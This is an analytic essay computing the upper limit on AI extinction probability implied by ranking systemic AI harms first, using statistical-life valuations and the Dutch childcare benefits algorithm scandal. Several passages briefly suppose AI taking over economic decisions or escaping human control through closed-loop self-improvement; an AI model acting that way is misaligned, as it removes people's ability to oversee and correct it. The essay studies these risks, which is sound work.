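# The Extinction Probability Implied by Ranking Systemic AI Harms First

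## The ranking and the probability limit it implies

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry chiefly that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Others put systemic harms first, meaning large social harms that go beyond any single AI system, such as entrenched discrimination, mass job loss or concentrated power. Extinction would be so large a loss that it can outweigh a serious social harm even at a low probability. Anyone who ranks systemic harms higher by expected loss therefore accepts an upper limit on how probable extinction is. Once someone has estimated the expected loss from systemic harms, dividing it by the loss extinction would cause gives that limit.

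### The ranking

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the ranking its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool like electricity or the internet, possibly transformative, that people can and should keep under control. They expect its effects to spread over decades because organizations and laws change slowly. Some readers took "normal" to mean harmless or predictable, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it means neither.

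The essay first works through accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI acting against the intent of its developer or user), all of which could in principle turn catastrophic. It then lists eleven harms below that level:

- entrenched bias and discrimination
- massive job losses in specific occupations
- worse labor conditions
- rising inequality
- power gathered in fewer hands
- loss of social trust
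- polluted public information
- a weaker free press
- backsliding in democracies
- mass surveillance
- support for authoritarianism

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is normal technology, systemic harms become "far more important than the catastrophic ones". They reason that these harms can arise without AI escaping human control. People and organizations use AI to advance their own interests, and AI amplifies instabilities that society already has. As precedent they point to the Industrial Revolution, with its rapid urbanization, harsh working conditions and exploitation.

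Narayanan and Kapoor also think these harms are "unlikely to be existential". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, such as an overt AI takeover, from accumulative existential risk, in which smaller AI-induced threats build up and erode political and economic structures. Narayanan and Kapoor say their shift of focus roughly matches this distinction, except that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on attackers, while they are concerned with "the current path of capitalism". If inequality or surveillance had a substantial chance of ending in extinction, one could rank them first for that reason alone. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forgo this argument, so the arithmetic behind their ranking has to rest on the damage these harms do short of extinction.

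The argument resumed in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several commentators replied that ordinary harms deserved the attention. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, grants that existential risk "deserves some attention" but objects that fixating on it ignores problems with existing AI, including military over-reliance on AI targeting and chatbots that have encouraged suicide. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who thinks that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse" but fears that the subject is crowding out policy on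 jobs.

Grossman and Mollick rank harms by how much public attention they deserve, which is a weaker claim than ranking them by expected loss. Someone could consistently believe that extinction is the larger expected loss and still want the next hour of debate to go to jobs, because an hour on jobs might achieve more. The limit derived below applies to Grossman and Mollick only if they also hold that systemic harms are the larger expected loss.

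### From the ranking to a limit

The standard way to compare uncertain outcomes is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of a million deaths counts as 100,000 expected deaths, and so does a 50% chance of 200,000. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same procedure in their essay, but they reject it as a basis for AI policy because they think the probabilities lack any grounding. A later section examines their reasons.

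The ranking depends on the whole product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which is how Benthall (2026) defines risk in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. Benthall repeats the common observation that the far more likely exposures are mundane. That is surely right, but extinction has by far the larger exposure, so showing that another harm is likelier is not enough to rank it above extinction.

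Some notation helps:

- S is the systemic loss: the expected loss that AI adds through a systemic harm over the period considered.
- E is the extinction loss: what would be lost if AI caused human extinction, in the same units as S.
- p is the probability that AI causes extinction in that period.

The expected loss from extinction is p × E, so the systemic harm ranks first when

S > p × E.

Dividing both sides by E gives

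p < S / E.

The ratio S / E is the probability cap, the highest extinction probability at which the ranking still holds. (At exactly the cap the two losses tie.)

Suppose AI adds 100,000 expected deaths through some systemic harm, and that extinction would kill all 8.2 billion living people. The cap on the probability of extinction is then 100,000 / 8,200,000,000, or about 1 in 82,000. The table shows how the two harms compare when the probability is above or below this cap.

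| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths from extinction | Relative to the systemic harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 million | 8,200 times as many |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | 82 times as many |
| 1 in 82,000 | 100,000 | equal |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | about one twelfth |

The cap on the extinction probability is proportional to the systemic loss, so a harm ten times as deadly would raise the cap tenfold. For the cap to reach 1%, the systemic harm would have to cause 82 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year.

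The essay's wording arguably implies a stricter cap on p than S / E. Narayanan and Kapoor call systemic harms *far* more important. If "far more" means at least ten times, the cap in the toy example falls to 1 in 820,000. They also rank these harms above catastrophic risks in general, which include disasters that would leave most people alive. The expected loss from those disasters must be added to the expected loss from extinction, which lowers the cap further.

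However, the claim covers the whole list, so the fair numerator is the combined loss from all eleven harms. The caps for separate harms can be added as long as they don't count the same loss twice, but wages lost to automation could easily be counted again under inequality.

### What makes the comparison fair

A careless choice of inputs can shift the cap by a factor of ten or more, in either direction.

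Both losses must cover the same period. If the 100,000 deaths in the toy example were a yearly figure and p were a probability over ten years, the true systemic loss would be a million deaths and the cap on p would be 1 in 8,200. From here on, this report uses a ten-year horizon unless stated otherwise. A harm must begin within those ten years, but its effects count for as long as they last. If AI displaces a worker in the ninth year and that worker earns less for the next twenty, all twenty years of lost earnings count.

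The harms must also be measured in the same unit. Comparing deaths with deaths is easy, but discrimination and job loss mostly reduce people's income, health or standing, so most real cases need a money value for a life, which the next section gives.

The deaths from the systemic harm and from extinction should be counted over the same population, which is easier to get wrong. Suppose that all 100,000 deaths occur in the United States. Dividing them by the country's 340 million residents limits the probability of extinction to at most 1 in 3,400. Dividing them by the world population gives 1 in 82,000, but this figure counts everyone in other countries as a victim of extinction while leaving out whatever the same systemic harm does there.

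Only the harm that AI adds should count. This follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's own description of AI as an amplifier of discrimination and inequality, which existed long before it. If some form of deprivation would kill 1 million people over the decade without AI and 1.1 million with it, the systemic loss is 100,000 lives. Likewise, p should exclude extinction from a nuclear war that would have happened anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about bioterrorism, which they decline to call an AI risk any more than an internet risk because so much information about bioweapons is already online.

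The calculation leaves out AI's benefits because the ranking compares only harms. AI may well save lives, for instance through better medical screening, and those lives matter a great deal to whether AI is good on balance. Subtracting 150,000 lives saved from the 100,000 lost would make both the systemic loss and the cap negative, and a probability cannot be below zero.

The cap applies only to literal extinction, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. The paper distinguishes this from irreversible civilizational collapse, which some people might survive, and from permanent human disempowerment, in which people might live in material comfort but could no longer steer civilization. Including these outcomes would muddle the comparison, because permanent disempowerment overlaps with the concentrated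 power and authoritarianism on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, so the same loss could be counted on both sides.

### A test of consistency

The calculation starts from a ranking and a guess at the size of a systemic harm, and works out which extinction probabilities are consistent with them. It does not estimate how likely extinction is, because it uses no evidence about whether AI systems could escape control or whether safeguards would hold. For example, it is inconsistent to expect 100,000 deaths from the systemic harm, rank that harm above extinction by expected loss, and put the chance of extinction at 1%. Someone who holds all three views could revise any one of them, or deny that expected loss is the right measure of importance, but the cap does not determine which change is right.

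Estimates of p have to come from elsewhere. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI researchers assign odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more to an AI catastrophe, though "catastrophe" may cover more than literal extinction. Ball reports a closer match to p from Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10%. If p is 10%, the systemic harm would have to cause 820 million expected deaths for the ranking to hold. A critic who finds such estimates baseless can consistently keep the ranking if their own probability is below the cap.

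Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking, however, is conditional on AI being normal technology. They say that they cannot be certain of their predictions, that they describe what they see as the median outcome, and that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. A median can be a poor guide to expected loss, because a 1% chance of extinction would barely change the median outcome but would mean 82 million expected deaths.

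Narayanan has also named a case where the condition might fail. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs will cause no abrupt change, because people will still do the hard-to-formalize work between tasks. Narayanan makes an exception for fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with no human in the process, and writes that it can break the balance that keeps people in control.

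So a reader who accepts the ranking if AI is normal technology, but is not sure that it is, has to average over both possibilities. Suppose this reader is 99% confident that AI is normal technology, and sees no extinction risk in that case and a 10% risk otherwise. The overall probability is 0.01 × 0.10, or 1 in 1,000, which is 82 times the cap in the toy example. To get under that cap with the other numbers unchanged, the reader would need to be more than 99.98% confident that AI is normal technology. If the systemic harm were larger, the cap would rise in proportion and the reader would need less confidence.

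## Extinction valued by the lives of people now alive

Comparing lost income with extinction requires putting a money value on a life. Regulators also need such a value to decide whether a safer road is worth its price. In the United States, they use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money value of preventing one expected death, inferred from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Multiplying a VSL by the number of people alive gives the extinction loss in dollars. This figure excludes people who would have been born later, so it is a minimum for anyone who values future generations.

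### Where the value of a statistical life comes from

In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a survey asks 100,000 people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the VSL is $10 million.

Economists also infer the figure from behavior. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe studies of what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets, and of the extra wages people earn for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on the wage studies. Economists often ask people to price a change in risk of around 1 in 10,000, and the size of that change matters for the objection discussed at the end.

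Current official figures are above $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated yearly) lists $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services' *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The $10 million used here is a round number within that range. Raising it to $14 million would lower the caps for money losses by a little under 30%. Where the systemic harm is itself a number of deaths, the VSL multiplies both losses and cancels, so comparing 100,000 deaths with extinction did not require a dollar value per life.

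Some agencies are using these values less. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) reports that the EPA announced in January 2026 that it would no longer put a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. This is a reason to doubt particular health estimates, but it doesn't provide an alternative value for a life.

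### Three valuations

The US valuation, used for harms within the United States, counts 340 million residents at $10 million each, for an extinction loss of $3.4 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The equal world valuation applies the same $10 million to all 8.2 billion people, for a loss of $82 quadrillion.

A VSL measures how much people will give up for safety, and the income-adjusted world valuation accounts for poorer people having less to give up. Kearsley assumes that Americans' VSL rises in proportion to their income over time, so that 1% more income means a 1% higher VSL. The valuation extends this assumption across countries, which is a bigger step, and multiplies $10 million by the ratio of world income per head to US income per head.

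The two incomes are easy to check. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $111.6 trillion in 2024 and $118.2 trillion in 2025, which is $13,600 and $14,400 a head for 8.2 billion people. For the United States, FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States* (2025) gives $85,810 in 2024. With the rounded values of $14,000 and $85,000,

$10 million × 14,000 / 85,000 ≈ $1.65 million per life,

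and 8.2 billion lives at that price come to about $13.5 quadrillion. Using 2024 incomes for both would lower the result by about 4%.

The table applies each valuation to a systemic loss of $1 trillion and also gives the loss needed for a cap of 1%.

| Valuation | Value per life | Extinction loss | Cap for a $1 trillion loss | Loss needed for a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | $10 million | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 3,400 | $34 trillion |
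| Equal world | $10 million | $82 quadrillion | 1 in 82,000 | $820 trillion |
| Income-adjusted world | about $1.65 million | $13.5 quadrillion | 1 in 13,500 | $135 trillion |

Valuing lives by income instead of equally raises a worldwide cap about sixfold, from 1 in 82,000 to 1 in 13,500, because US income per head is about six times the world average at market exchange rates. The IMF also reports world output at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. On that measure, world income in 2024 was about $24,100 a head, so a life would be worth $2.8 million and the cap would rise by a factor of only 3.6. Market exchange rates are the right choice as long as the systemic loss is also in market dollars.

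Neither world valuation is clearly fairer. Counting every death equally is morally appealing. But if lives count equally because a dollar means more to a poor person, then a poor worker's lost wages should also count for more, which would raise the systemic loss along with the extinction loss. Combining equal lives with unadjusted dollars therefore understates systemic harms relative to extinction. The income-adjusted valuation avoids this by measuring both losses by what people would pay, but it values the average person's life at a sixth of an American's, which is awkward for anyone whose main concern is inequality.

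Under the income adjustment, extinction costs about 118 years of output everywhere, because $10 million is about 118 times US output per head. For a harm that costs 1% of one year's output, the cap on the extinction probability is therefore roughly 1 in 11,800, whether the harm affects the United States or the whole world.

Extinction would kill newborns and ninety-year-olds alike, and a single value per life may not suit them all. In February the US consumer safety regulator, the CPSC (2026), ended a policy that had given children's lives a higher value. For extinction, adjusting for age makes little difference. Kearsley's estimates are for people aged about 40, who have 40.7 years left on average, so a VSL of $10 million works out to about $246,000 per year of life. Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans would lose about 14.6 billion years of life if all of them died in 2033. At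 $246,000 each, those years are worth $3.6 quadrillion, only 5% more than the US valuation.

### What a government should pay to lower the risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones used the same $10 million in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). A 1% risk of death times $10 million is $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. A systemic harm must therefore cost Americans over $100,000 each to outrank a 1% chance of extinction. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year for every resident, or about 12% of GDP per head.

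The sum is so large because people value their remaining years highly compared with what they spend in any one of them. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, and $10 million is about 180 times that. (The multiple is higher than 118 because people consume only part of GDP.)

Jones then builds a model in which a typical person chooses between consuming now and spending to lower a single extinction risk that arrives after ten years. By then, a 40-year-old will have about 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones cuts the value of life to $7.5 million. Applying a discount rate (the yearly percentage by which later costs and benefits count for less) reduces it further, to about 120 years of consumption. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a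 year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, generally because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending, though the expected loss would still be $10,000 a person. Someone who ranks harms by expected loss could therefore oppose spending anything on extinction risk and still have to rank it above a systemic harm that costs $5,000 a person.

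Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's own rules for cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9.
2. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
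3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years brings the value down to $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley expect the measures that would achieve this cut to cost less than $400 billion. The benefits to Americans alive in 2025 come to about $517 billion, so the measures pass the test even if no other benefits count. Neither this calculation nor Jones's baseline gives any weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent.

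These inputs are deliberately cautious. Under the US valuation, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion, about five times as much. Leaving out the discount accounts for a factor of two, and the higher VSL for a factor of 1.4. Most of the remaining difference is because extinction kills everyone, while Shulman and Thornley's catastrophe may spare four people in nine.

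Discounting affects a probability cap only when the two losses fall at different times, because otherwise it reduces both equally. If a systemic harm did its damage immediately and extinction came at the end of the decade, a 7% rate would roughly halve the present value of the extinction loss and double the cap.

### A check that uses welfare instead of a VSL

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, measure losses in utility, a measure of how well off people are, instead of using a VSL. They compare two futures. In one, humans keep control and the economy grows by 1.75% a year with no extinction risk from AI. In the other, AI takes over the main economic decisions and growth jumps to 30% a year, but the takeover has a one-off chance of immediately killing everyone. They look for the extinction probability at which a planner who cares only about human welfare would be indifferent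 between the two.

Write W₀ for total welfare in the slow, safe future and W₁ for total welfare in the fast one if humanity survives. Extinction brings utility to zero, so the planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, which gives

p = (W₁ − W₀) / W₁.

This has the same form as the probability cap, with the welfare lost from missing the faster growth divided by the welfare lost through extinction. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, with a 3% discount rate, p is 0.28%, so forgoing 30% growth forever would be a worse expected loss than extinction only if the chance of extinction were below 0.28%.

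The tolerable risk is low because utility in the baseline model has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula in which a parameter θ sets how averse people are to risk. Utility has a ceiling whenever θ is above 1, and their baseline is θ = 1.5. People already near the ceiling gain little from more consumption but lose nearly everything by dying. The tolerable risk rises to about 45% at θ = 1, where there is no ceiling, and falls to about 0.001% at θ = 2.

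The model's results are so far apart that it is a weak check on the VSL, and its baseline fits the VSL evidence poorly. Solving the equations backwards from the published results shows that people today initially consume about 47,000 times the level at which utility is zero. At θ = 1.5, this makes survival worth around 14,000 years of consumption, compared with 180 in Jones's paper, partly because the model's future never ends while Jones values one lifetime. If people instead started at 100 times the zero level, survival would be worth about 600 years of consumption, and the tolerable risk would be about 6% instead of 0.28%. The 0.28% therefore depends heavily on where utility reaches zero, and wage studies and surveys are a better basis for valuing the extinction loss.

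### Whether a price for small risks can cover everyone's death

An obvious objection to all three valuations is that they apply the VSL to risks far larger than those it was estimated from. Economists measure it on risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the EPA warns that it is not a measure of what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. Multiplying it by a whole population seems to use it that way. The US valuation comes to more than a century of the country's output, which Americans could never pay.

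However, the extinction loss enters the comparison only after multiplication by p. Dividing both losses by the number of people gives an equivalent formula for the cap:

cap = systemic loss per person / VSL.

A worldwide loss of $1 trillion is about $122 a person, and $122 divided by $10 million is 1 in 82,000. At the cap, the comparison is therefore between losing $122 and facing a 1 in 82,000 risk of death. That risk is smaller than the risks economists usually study, and the comparison doesn't require anyone to put a price on certain death.

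The reply also works against someone who thinks extinction is far more likely than the cap. Even if willingness to pay does not rise in proportion to risk, people would surely pay more to escape a 10% risk of death than to escape a risk of 1 in 82,000. So a person who puts extinction at 10% can't consistently rank a $122 loss above it.

The reply weakens as the systemic harm grows. At $10 million a life, a cap of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a loss of $1,000 a person, which is $340 billion for the United States and $8.2 trillion for the world. Under the income adjustment, the loss is $165 a person, or about $1.35 trillion for the world. Larger harms push the cap above the usual range of evidence. At a cap of 1%, the calculation assumes that people would each give up $100,000 to avoid the risk, which is more than many of them have.

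Jones's paper gives some idea of the error. At a 1% risk, a shortcut that treats willingness to pay as proportional to risk puts optimal spending at 40% of GDP, while the full model gives 15.8%. At a 0.5% risk, the figures are closer, at about 10% and 8.3%. Most of the gap at 1% arises because the shortcut also understates how quickly the safety gained from each extra dollar falls. Correcting only that in Jones's equations lowers the 40% to about 21%. The remaining drop to 15.8% arises because people who have already given up a lot are less willing to give up more. For this reason, a constant VSL overstates the extinction loss at high risks, and the true cap is higher than the calculated one.

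There is little evidence from real behavior at this scale. The nearest case in Jones's paper is Covid-19, a shared mortality risk of about 0.3% to which Americans responded by giving up nearly 4% of GDP. This does not show what they would pay to eliminate the whole risk, because giving up that output prevented only some of the deaths, and Jones sees little sign that 4% was the right amount.

Other considerations lower the cap. Most people have not chosen to run a risk of extinction from AI, so one could argue that the relevant sum is what they would demand to accept it. That sum is not limited by their income, and many people would refuse any offer if the risk were high enough. VSLs are also estimated from risks that kill one person while that person's family and country survive. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that people should be more averse to a risk that strikes everyone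 together than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. They add that the heads of AI companies, who may take the gamble for everyone else, are probably less cautious than average. Shulman and Thornley would put a higher value on preventing deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic than on preventing traffic deaths, much as the EPA and the UK Treasury have recommended a higher VSL for cancer.

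For a cap of 1 in 10,000 or less, the ordinary VSL is a reasonable price for each person's own risk, though it omits what people would pay for others to survive. Near 1%, treating willingness to pay as proportional to risk makes the cap too low, but in Jones's model this accounts for the smaller part of a gap of about 2.5 times. The error is therefore probably much smaller than the sixfold difference between the two world valuations.

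## Algorithmic discrimination against extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor's list of systemic harms begins with entrenched bias and discrimination. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good first case because it involved an algorithm and the government has put a monetary value on the damage.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays working parents an allowance for registered childcare. In 2013 the tax authority, which enforces the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm. Developers built the model by comparing examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model scored each new application on several risk factors, including citizenship, and applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher. Civil servants investigated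 parents with high scores but could not see why a score was high.

The tax authority suspended the benefits of the parents selected. It could accuse them of fraud over a missing signature or a late payment and demand large sums back at once. Families often fell into debt, and some lost their homes or broke up. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

By October 2026 about 70,000 people had come forward as possible victims and the government had recognised 44,000 of them, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, expects to complete the compensation programme by the end of 2027 within a budget approaching €12 billion. With a euro at $1.17, that is about $14 billion. Valuing 18 million Dutch residents at $10 million each gives an extinction loss of $180 trillion, so

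cap = $14 billion / $180 trillion ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This counts the whole bill as one decade's systemic loss, as if AI caused a scandal of this size in the Netherlands every ten years.

The bill is a rough measure of what families lost. It comes to about €270,000 per recognised parent, but the average award after a full assessment is €40,400, and about 60% of parents received the minimum of €30,000. These figures come from the government's answers in the Dutch parliamentary finance committee's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, 2026). Much of the rest goes to further damage claims, children, former partners, debt relief and the staff who run the programme. By the end of 2025 the basic awards had cost just over €1.7 billion. Counting only those awards would lower the cap to about 1 in 90,000, but would leave out real damage that many parents are still claiming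 for.

The number of victims is also in dispute. The newspaper NRC reported in June that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the government called the article incorrect and incomplete and argued that the postal records at issue cannot settle who was a victim. If NRC is right and the bill fell in proportion to the number of victims, the cap would be 1 in 24,000.

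The cost could also grow. In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, and three members of parliament have questioned the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). Doubling the cost would raise the cap to about 1 in 6,400.

### How much of the harm AI added

Attribution is a bigger problem than either dispute. Amnesty International says in its question-and-answer sheet, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), that it does not know how many people the model selected, because parents' files did not record it. Amnesty considers the model a small but important part of the scandal, alongside harsh rules and a merciless recovery policy. For example, officials could accuse parents of intent or gross negligence simply because the parents had received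 more than €10,000 in benefits or owed more than €3,000.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed data on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and 2018, and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published an account of the results. The Institute compared the odds of a bad outcome for people of foreign and Dutch descent at each step of enforcement. In 2014 the odds of selection by the risk model were 8.4 times as high for people of foreign descent as for people of Dutch descent. If the two groups had been the same size, people of foreign descent would have made up 89 of every 100 people selected.

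For investigations by CAF, a team of officials that pursued suspected organised fraud, the ratio was 16.1. The Institute's comparison does not adjust for income or the size of the allowance, and the model and CAF handled different sets of cases. So it can't show that officials would have been more biased than the model at the same task, but it gives little reason to think they would have been fair.

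If the tax authority had enough staff for only a fixed number of investigations a year, it would have investigated just as many families without the model, chosen in some other way, and the same rules would have ruined them. The model would then have mainly changed which families suffered rather than how many, and the financial loss added by AI could be close to zero. If the model led the authority to open more cases, or made officials more suspicious of the parents they investigated, AI's share of the loss would be larger. It is hard to say which is closer to the truth without knowing whom the model selected. If AI's share were one tenth, the cap would be 1 in 130,000.

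### From one scandal to the world

Other countries have used similar systems. Fortune (2024) reported on an Amnesty study of Danish welfare algorithms, one of which used nationality to look for people still collecting benefits after moving abroad. According to Amnesty, 90% of the cases opened because of that algorithm did not involve fraud.

Discrimination as a whole costs far more than any single scandal. *The Economic Burden of Racial, Ethnic, and Educational Health Inequities in the US* (LaVeist et al., 2023) put the cost of racial and ethnic health inequities at $421 billion to $451 billion for 2018, counting extra medical care, lost work and early deaths. Citigroup's *Closing the Racial Inequality Gaps* (2020) estimated that discrimination against Black Americans in pay, housing, education and business lending had cost the US economy $16 trillion over 20 years. About $13 trillion of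 this is lost business revenue, which overstates lost output because revenue includes payments to suppliers.

Ten years at the higher health figure would cost about $4.5 trillion and give a US cap of roughly 1 in 760. However, only the increase due to AI counts, and most of the $4.5 trillion would be lost even if hospitals and insurers stopped using algorithms. If AI made these inequities 5% worse, the loss due to AI would be $225 billion and the cap about 1 in 15,000.

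An algorithm adds to discrimination where it is more biased than the procedure it replaces, or where it makes decisions that nobody would otherwise have made. There is some reason to expect this to happen often. Officials' prejudices vary, so an applicant treated unfairly by one may get a fair hearing from another, but a national scoring system applies the same bias to everybody. Where an algorithm is fairer than the officials it replaces, the improvement is a benefit and is not counted in the sum of harms.

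If AI adds $100 billion a year in discrimination losses worldwide for ten years, the total is $1 trillion. As before, a loss of that size caps the extinction probability at about 1 in 82,000 on the equal world valuation and 1 in 13,500 on the income-adjusted one. The $100 billion is an assumption, equal to about seven Dutch scandals every year with the full cost of each attributed to AI. At the Dutch cost of about $320,000 per recognised parent, $1 trillion would correspond to roughly 3.1 million ruined families.

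The loss assumed here looks generous next to the documented harm. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class biased hiring and lending algorithms as individual and local risks, along with self-driving car crashes and privacy leaks. They estimate that these risks already harm thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. The documented cases must be an undercount, since the Dutch parents could not have known that an algorithm had scored them. Still, a loss ten times as large would raise the cap only to 1 in 8,200 on the equal valuation.

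### What money leaves out

Compensation can cover a family's debts, but it is a poor measure of the harm to a parent whom the state labels a fraudster partly because of their nationality. Amnesty objected in 2021 that the Dutch scheme offered no effective redress for the discrimination itself. If the model changed only who suffered, the total financial loss would not reflect the discrimination at all.

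So the money figures are surely too low. The last column of the table gives the factor by which each loss would have to grow for the cap to reach 1%.

| Case | Systemic loss over ten years | Cap | Multiplier for a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch bill, all due to AI | $14 billion | 1 in 13,000 | 130 |
| Dutch bill, one tenth due to AI | $1.4 billion | 1 in 130,000 | 1,300 |
| US health inequities, 5% worse | $225 billion | 1 in 15,000 | 150 |
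| Worldwide, equal valuation | $1 trillion | 1 in 82,000 | 820 |
| Worldwide, income-adjusted valuation | $1 trillion | 1 in 13,500 | 135 |

A multiplier of 820 is hard to judge intuitively, so it helps to compare the harm with deaths. A 1% chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths, or about 26 for each of the 3.1 million families. The ranking would therefore require each family's ordeal to be worse than 26 deaths. In the Dutch case, if the whole bill were due to AI, each family's ordeal would have to be worse than four deaths.

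Some of these families may well have suffered something as bad as a death. If all of them did, the multiplier would be about 31 and the worldwide cap 1 in 2,600. Even suffering equal to four deaths per family would raise the cap only to about 1 in 650.

A multiplier of 820 is easier to defend if the harm reaches many people. Discrimination also humiliates people who are never investigated, when they learn that the state treats people like them as suspects. Suppose AI made a billion people second-class citizens. The cap would reach 1% if the loss to each was as bad as an 8% chance of death, which is quite believable for a lifetime of inferior status. But this scenario is much worse than the world in which the Dutch scandal happened, and anyone relying on it would have to estimate its probability. If that were one in ten, the loss to each person would need to be as bad as an 82% chance of death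 for the cap to reach 1%.

Extinction would also be unjust, since most of its victims would never have agreed to the risk and many would have gained little from AI. Any extra weight for injustice should therefore go partly to extinction, whose injustice the VSL also leaves out. One can reply that discrimination is a special kind of wrong because it marks some people as worth less than others, while extinction would kill everyone alike. That may justify some additional weight for discrimination, but it is hard to see how it could justify a factor in the hundreds.

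Some philosophers would reject a multiplier because they think no number can express the priority of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gives equal basic liberties priority over economic gains of any size and holds that a society may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty. This is a good reason not to trade equal treatment for GDP, but it doesn't place discrimination above extinction, because extinction would also end everyone's liberties. A stronger view would give preventing injustice absolute priority over preventing deaths, but then preventing a single discriminatory benefit decision would matter more than preventing certain extinction, which hardly anyone believes. If the priority is merely very large, some number of deaths must outweigh it, so a multiplier can express it.

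Justice is more plausible as a limit on what governments may do. On this view, a state must not profile people by nationality, even if profiling would catch more fraud or save more lives. The limit can be absolute without absurd results, since a state can respect it and still work to prevent extinction. But someone who puts discrimination first for this reason is ranking duties and has made no claim about which expected loss is larger, so the cap does not apply to them. They can still use expected value for other purposes.

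T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) suggests comparing people's complaints one at a time, which is another way to avoid adding up losses. A Dutch victim lost about $320,000, if the bill per recognised parent is a fair measure, while a 1% risk of death amounts to a loss of $100,000 at the usual value of a statistical life. The victim therefore has the stronger complaint, and would at any extinction risk below about 3%.

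This is far more favourable to the ranking than the caps in the table, but it compares a harm that has already happened with one that is still only a risk. If both are judged in advance, most people don't know whether an algorithm will ever select them, and a worldwide loss of $1 trillion is an expected loss of only $122 per person. If both are judged afterwards, the victim's complaint would be compared with that of someone who has died.

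The argument is stronger for people who can tell in advance that they are likely targets, such as foreign nationals applying under a system that scores citizenship. Measured in money, their complaint would match a 1% risk of death if they had about a one in three chance of a loss like the Dutch parents'. If the ordeal is as bad as dying, a 1% chance would be enough. Foreign-born parents who claimed the Dutch allowance may well have faced a chance that high, since they make up about half of the recognised victims.

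## Job losses against extinction

Job losses are easier to price than discrimination because economists have followed the earnings of laid-off workers for decades. The number of people AI will put out of work is harder to estimate.

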